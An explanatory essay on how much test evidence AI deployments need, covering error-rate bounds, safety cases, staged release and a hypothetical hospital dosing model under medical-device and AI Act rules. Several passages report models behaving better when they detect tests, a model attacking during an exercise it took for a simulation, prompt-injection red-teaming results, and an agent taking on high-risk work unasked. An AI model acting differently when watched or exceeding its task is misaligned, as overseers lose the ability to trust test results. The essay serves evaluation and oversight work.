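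A changed model needs new evidence that it meets the target, but repeated attempts can eventually produce a pass without any real improvement. Suppose passing requires 100 trials with no failures. A system that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of passing. If the developer submits five versions that all have this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. Anyone judging the result therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

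People who attack a system also change their methods. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, deceiving the agent much as a fraudster deceives a person. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models against such attacks, so Astra may resist GPT-Red better than it resists unfamiliar attackers.

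In a separate evaluation, the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 curated attacks on Astra in coding, computer-use and other tool-using tasks. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%. That test didn't use dots, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a clean result against one attacker doesn't establish how a model will do against another.

Graders also make mistakes. Automatic graders flagged one Astra run in each of two tests with a simulated four-hour time budget, but OpenAI reviewed both runs manually and found they were false alarms. Reviewing only the flagged runs can lower the failure count but never raise it, so testers should also check a sample of apparent passes. If a grader catches a random 80% of failures, 3,000 runs without a flag give an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. More runs won't reveal a kind of failure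 that the grader always misses.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Suppose a model detects a fraction *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials show how it would behave in real use, so the upper limit becomes 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). With 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.2% if the model detects half of them, and 10% if it detects 99%, which leaves only 30 informative trials.

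Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. In the coding simulation, the share of samples showing awareness was 9.6%. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed awareness, the reduction in serious flags was similar, at 57% instead of 53%. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

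Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's exercise might be a simulation, and it may have attacked partly because it believed nothing in the exercise was real. Testers therefore can't assume that recognition always hides failures. They could compare test results with records of real use, or make tests so similar to ordinary work that the model has few signs that it is being tested.

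### When the target is out of reach

Limiting permissions is often the easiest remedy. If the shop caps automatic refunds at $50, its $1,000 monthly harm limit allows an error rate of 2% instead of 0.05% on 1,000 payments, and it needs only 150 error-free trials instead of 6,000. Limiting the number of automatic payments also raises the tolerable error rate.

Narrowing the use can also help. For example, the shop might automate only refunds for which a courier has confirmed the return. Confirming a given failure rate would take just as many trials, but the shop could collect representative cases more easily and would keep the hardest refunds away from the agent.

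An independent safeguard lets testers split a strict target into two easier ones. To show that harmful errors occur at most once in 100,000 uses, the shop would need 300,000 clean trials. Alternatively, it could show that the agent makes a harmful error at most once in 1,000 uses and that the safeguard misses at most one in 100 of those errors. This seems to take only 3,000 clean trials of the agent and a test in which the safeguard catches all of 300 harmful errors.

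But an agent that errs once in 1,000 uses would make 300 real errors only after about 300,000 uses. The shop would have to plant errors instead and justify treating them as similar to real ones.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before the agents act, along with custom rules and a protected workspace for each agent. OpenAI tested the check on 30 forbidden actions of each kind. Even if it caught all 30 actions of one kind, its true miss rate for that kind could still be about 10%.

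Staged release collects evidence from real use while limiting the harm. After n clean uses, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n. If the next stage adds another n uses, the shop should expect at most about three failures. If it adds 10n uses, the shop could expect up to 30. Before each stage begins, the shop should set its size and the result needed to continue. After a failure, it should fix the cause and restart the count for everything the fix could affect.

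The stages of a release also have to last long enough to reveal slow-surfacing errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company restricted Astra's initial internal use before giving more staff access, but planned only days between giving access to the first outside organisations and to paying ChatGPT users. A few days can reveal common faults but leave little time to discover errors that take weeks to surface, such as a wrong refund that the shop notices only in its monthly accounts.

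If none of these measures is enough, the organisation should not deploy the system for that use. The shop can't run the 30 million clean trials needed to rule out a one in ten million chance of bankruptcy, so it shouldn't give the agent the permission that makes bankruptcy possible. A developer can also reject one version of a model and run the product on another. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day before it launched dots on the existing GPT-6 Astra.

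### Safety cases

A decision to deploy usually depends on several kinds of evidence, and a safety case sets out how they fit together. It starts with a claim about a particular system and use, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The shop might claim that its agent will cause no more than $1,000 of expected harm a month, and support this with five smaller claims:

- The agent pays wrongly in at most 0.05% of requests, because it made no wrong payments in 6,000 replayed cases.
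- Those cases resemble future requests, because the shop compared their products, languages and fraud attempts with recent business.
- No payment can exceed $2,000, because engineers checked and tested the code that enforces the limit.
- Staff will notice a rise in wrong payments, because they found the ones the shop planted in a drill.
- The tested version is the one in use, because the software blocks payments if anyone changes the model or its tools.

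Pan and colleagues recommend a similar document, which they call a reliability case. It also lists the changes that should trigger new tests.

A safety case is useful mainly because it can combine a statistical limit with design arguments and operating history. It also makes the assumptions easier to challenge. If the shop has just started selling in Brazil, a reviewer can see that the second claim no longer holds, so the 6,000 clean cases are weak evidence.

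But if the shop is 95% sure of each of the five claims, it may be only 75% sure that all of them are true.

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe, so they look for evidence that supports this. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that it had missed key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

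An organisation can reduce this bias by setting the target before anyone writes the case and paying a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe. That team needs access to every test the developer ran, including those left out of the case, and enough time to run its own.

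## One model in three hospital uses

Suppose a hospital buys a model that reads each medication order together with the patient's record and judges whether the drug and dose are safe. The hospital could use it in three ways:

- In use A, the model writes a note about drug interactions, such as an antibiotic that makes a blood thinner more likely to cause bleeding. A pharmacist reads the note and checks the order.
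- In use B, the model proposes a dose, and a clinician approves it with one click.
- In use C, the model changes the order itself.

The hospital and its figures are hypothetical. It handles 100,000 orders a year, 1% of uncaught errors cause serious harm, and the hospital will accept one such harm in ten years. An error is any output that would lead to a wrong order if nobody caught it, so a note that leaves out a dangerous interaction counts. To keep the comparison simple, the model has the same error rate in all three uses, though a real hospital would have to measure the rate for each use.

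### How accurate the model has to be

The hospital handles a million orders over ten years. One in 100 uncaught errors causes serious harm, so keeping the expected number of serious harms below one in that period means keeping uncaught errors below 1 in 10,000 orders. The limit is the same for all three uses because a wrong dose does the same damage whoever approved it.

This example assumes that pharmacists catch 95% of errors in use A, clinicians catch 60% in use B and nobody catches any in use C. Dividing 1 in 10,000 by the share missed gives the limit for the model itself, which is 1 in 500 for A, 1 in 4,000 for B and 1 in 10,000 for C. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 1,500, 12,000 and 30,000 trials without a failure, respectively.

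A model that errs once in 1,000 orders makes 100 errors a year. In use A, pharmacists miss five of them, which causes a serious harm about once in 20 years. In use B, clinicians miss 40, which causes a serious harm every two and a half years. In use C, all 100 go uncaught and cause one serious harm a year. The model is therefore accurate enough only for use A.

The model could still fail the test for A, because it has only a 22% chance of handling 1,500 orders without an error. A test of 8,500 orders that allows up to ten errors would confirm the same limit, and the model would pass it about three-quarters of the time.

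The result for A also depends heavily on the pharmacists, who with this model have to catch at least 90% of errors. None of the reviewers in the experiments described earlier quite reached that rate. If the pharmacists caught 95 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 90%. The cautious limit for the model would then be 1 in 1,000, with no margin left, and the hospital would need 3,000 clean trials instead of 1,500.

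Suppose ten such hospitals merge, so that use C covers a million orders a year. If the group still accepts only one serious harm in ten years, uncaught errors have to stay below 1 in 100,000, and the test needs 300,000 trials without an error. At five minutes per order, a pharmacist would need more than 12 years of full-time work to check them. The limit for A would tighten to 1 in 5,000, so the model that errs once in 1,000 orders would no longer qualify for any of the three uses.

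The group could avoid this by letting each hospital keep its own tolerance, and would then accept one serious harm a year in total. One argument for this is that each patient's risk stays the same. But a faulty update would now reach all ten hospitals on the same day, which is a good reason to limit the group's total harm as well.

### How the schemes classify the three uses

Some hospital drugs can kill at the wrong dose, so the table uses death as the worst outcome. The hospital figures are assumed.

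| | A: interaction notes | B: one-click approval | C: changes orders itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Highest error rate for the model | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Clean trials needed | 1,500 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| Clean trials at ten times the volume | 15,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| Does a model that errs once in 1,000 orders qualify? | Yes | No | No |
| IMDRF grid | II, arguably III | III | IV |
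| EU Rule 11, read literally | III | III | III |
| EU Rule 11, under the guidance | IIa, arguably IIb | IIb | III |
| IEC 61508 | Just short of SIL 1 | Just short of SIL 1 | Just short of SIL 1 |
| MIL-STD-882E | Index 3 | Index 2 | Index 1 |
| AI company policies | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |

The IMDRF grid and the EU guidance rank the uses in the same order as the calculation because both depend partly on how directly the output leads to treatment. Use A is the hardest to place. A note that only lists interactions informs care, but the IMDRF's definition of driving care includes "enhanced support to safe and effective use of medicinal products", which could describe the same note. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), by the trade association COCIR, says the two definitions overlap.

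Rule 11 puts all three uses in the same class if read literally, because the class depends only on what a wrong decision could do to the patient. The Johner Institute, a German medical device consultancy, reads it this way. It puts apps that calculate chemotherapy doses in class III and, for some drugs, software that checks the safety of a patient's medicines. Use C might also reach class III under a separate rule for therapeutic software whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. Under that rule, software that adjusts a patient's depression therapy by itself is in class III, but it is in class IIa if a specialist uses its results to choose the therapy.

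The Commission's proposed rewrite of Rule 11, which COCIR quotes, seems meant to put use A in class IIa, B in class IIb and C in class III. But the first exception puts software in class III if its output is for a critical situation with a risk of death, whatever role the output plays. Since the strictest applicable rule prevails, all three uses could end up in class III again. The reform was still under debate in September, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

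COCIR would instead base the class on whether a health professional oversees the output. In a critical situation, A and B would both be in class IIa and C in class III. COCIR's members would benefit from lower classes for reviewed software, but a regulator can at least check whether there is oversight. The rule groups one-click approval (B) with a pharmacist's check (A), although it is closer to automation (C) in the hospital's calculation. The model has to be eight times as accurate for B as for A, but only two and a half times as accurate for C as for B. COCIR does want oversight to be clinically meaningful rather than merely formal, and a regulator applying that standard might decide that one click doesn't qualify.

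IEC 61508 gives the same result for every use because it counts the reviewer as part of the system. One serious harm in ten years of continuous operation is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, slightly above the highest rate allowed for SIL 1, so none of the three uses needs a SIL. That doesn't make them safe, because the hospital's tolerance is lenient by industrial standards. If it accepted only one harm in 20 years, all three uses would need SIL 1. A tenfold rise in volume leaves the hourly target unchanged, but to meet it, the model's error rate per order has to fall to a tenth of what it was.

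Under the military matrix, A is "influential" and B is "redundant", but B qualifies only if several independent protections, such as a pharmacist's check and a dose alarm, remain after the click. Without them, a cautious analyst would give B the same index as C. The categories were written for software that controls hardware, so they fit medication orders only loosely.

The AI companies' policies don't distinguish between the uses because a wrong dose is far below their thresholds for severe harm. If the model has dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity, it needs the same safeguards whether it writes notes or changes orders.

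### When approval becomes automatic

Suppose the hospital buys a better model for use B, with an error rate of exactly 1 in 4,000. It makes 25 errors a year, of which clinicians catch 15. The ten that get through each year cause one serious harm every ten years. Clinicians seldom find a mistake, so over time they start approving doses without reading them. If their catch rate falls to 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers, about 22 errors a year get through and cause one serious harm every four to five years. If they catch nothing, there is a serious harm every four years, and use B differs from use C only in that clinicians still click to approve each dose.

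The hospital's ordinary records would barely show this. Rejections of wrong doses would fall from 15 a year to three or four, among 100,000 orders and all the correct doses that clinicians reject for other reasons. Counting injuries would help even less. Even if no errors were caught, the hospital would have a 78% chance of going a year without a serious harm, and a 29% chance of going five years.

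### What would force a new assessment

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs to file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. One exception is a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission each time, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

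The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is intended to let makers improve AI devices repeatedly while giving reasonable assurance that the devices are safe and effective. For use B, the maker might plan to retrain the model every quarter and release each version only if it handles 12,000 new test orders without an error. The changes should stay within the device's intended use, so a plan for B shouldn't include moving the model to use C.

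These rules cover changes the maker makes to the device. If clinicians stop reading, the device hasn't changed, so nobody has to submit anything. If A or B falls under the US exemption for advice a clinician can check, there is no earlier submission to compare with. The exemption depends on what the maker intends, so it doesn't lapse when clinicians stop checking.

Europe's proposed device reform takes a similar approach. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), notified bodies would sort changes into those a manufacturer can make without prior notification, those it can make without prior approval and those that need approval first. The notified body and the manufacturer could also agree on a change control plan.

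*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act treats a change to a high-risk system as a "substantial modification" if the initial assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. The maker can make this less likely by covering more possible changes in the initial assessment.

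Article 25 determines who has to arrange the new assessment. If the hospital switched off the approval step, turning B into C, that would probably be a substantial modification, making the hospital the system's legal provider. Under the amended text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider would have to give the hospital enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing.

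Article 25 also applies if the hospital gives a high-risk purpose to a system that isn't high-risk, such as a general office assistant. The original provider can then avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that did so anyway would have to assess the system with much less information. Schnurr notes that a separate duty on suppliers has no such exception, so it is unclear whether the hospital could still demand some help.

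According to Schnurr, EU product guidance doesn't require a new assessment to repeat tests of aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. If the model passed 12,000 trials without a failure for use B, and the software already sent each approved order by itself, those trials would count towards the 30,000 needed for use C. The hospital would need another 18,000.

These duties don't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and that may change. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the proposed device reform would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. EU device law already has a similar rule, under which anyone who changes a device's intended purpose generally takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

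Both laws rely on the purpose the maker declares. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) look for that purpose in the instructions, technical documentation and sales materials, which do not change when ward staff gradually pay less attention.

The draft guidelines also contain a test that relies less on the maker's wording. An AI component of a regulated product counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its declared purpose. One example is software that saves energy in a gas appliance but could cause a carbon monoxide leak if it failed. If the dosing model were part of an infusion pump, its maker couldn't avoid this test by calling it a convenience feature. But the test is about what happens if the component fails, so the result wouldn't change when clinicians stopped reading.

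IEC 61508 comes closest to covering the drift from B to C. The standard requires a team to analyze how a change to a safety system would affect safety before making it, then return to the earliest stage of the work that the change affects. Reasons for a modification include a change in how people use the equipment and evidence that it performs below its target. A measured fall in the catch rate would qualify, but someone has to measure it first, and hospitals don't normally run their medication software under this standard.

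### Changes that trigger no rule

The table shows which changes would lead to a new assessment and who could know about them.

| Change | Who could know | What would force a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The maker replaces the model | The maker | FDA and EU rules on changes, unless an approved plan covers it |
| The hospital switches off approval | The hospital | EU device law now, Article 25 from 2028 |
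| Clinicians approve without reading | The hospital, if it plants errors | Nothing |
| Orders rise tenfold | The hospital, and the maker if it hosts the model | Nothing |
| Another system's update alters the model's inputs | The other system's maker and the hospital, each in part | Nothing |
| Staff start asking a general assistant about doses | The hospital, in part | Possibly Article 25 |

Schnurr gives a hospital example of the altered inputs. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a ward alarm uses that estimate to decide how sensitive it should be. The first system's maker releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm now receives scores on a different scale from the ones its maker tested it with, so it may miss patients who are getting worse, even though the alarm itself has not changed. The dosing model would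 have the same problem if an update changed how the hospital's laboratory software estimated kidney function.

Schnurr also considers the general assistant unresolved. If staff gradually start using it for high-risk work, there may be no single decision that changes its purpose. A strict reading of Article 25 would turn many ordinary organisations into providers of high-risk systems, while a lenient one would leave the practice unassessed. An agent could create the same problem by taking on such work as part of a broader task, without anyone deciding that it should.

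Small updates can also add up. Ten updates that each raised the error rate by 10% would take it from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 1,500. Schnurr suggests periodic checks of whether a series of minor changes has become a substantial modification, though these checks would add to the cost of compliance. For the dosing model, the hospital could keep the original version and run it and the current version on the same orders once a year.

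The information needed to notice these changes is split between the maker and the hospital. The maker knows which version is running and what changed in it, but often knows little about how customers use the product. The AI Act also doesn't appear to require a hospital that modifies a system to tell the original maker. The hospital knows how many orders it handles, how long clinicians take to click and what they reject. It can also plant errors and measure how often clinicians catch them.

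A regulator that combines reports from many hospitals can detect an increase in harm that a single hospital can't. If 100 hospitals like this one drifted from B to C, their serious harms would rise from about ten a year to about 25. That increase would be hard to miss if the hospitals reported every case, but staff would have to recognise that the software had contributed. The regulator also couldn't tell from the total whether the model, the reviewers or the patients had changed.

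One remedy is to put the assumptions into the intended purpose. The maker could declare that use B is for up to 100,000 orders a year, in hospitals whose clinicians catch at least 60% of planted errors. A hospital that exceeded the volume or fell below the catch rate would then be using the product outside its declared purpose, which is much closer to what the existing rules treat as a change. Makers would lose customers by setting such limits, so regulators or hospitals would probably have to insist on them.
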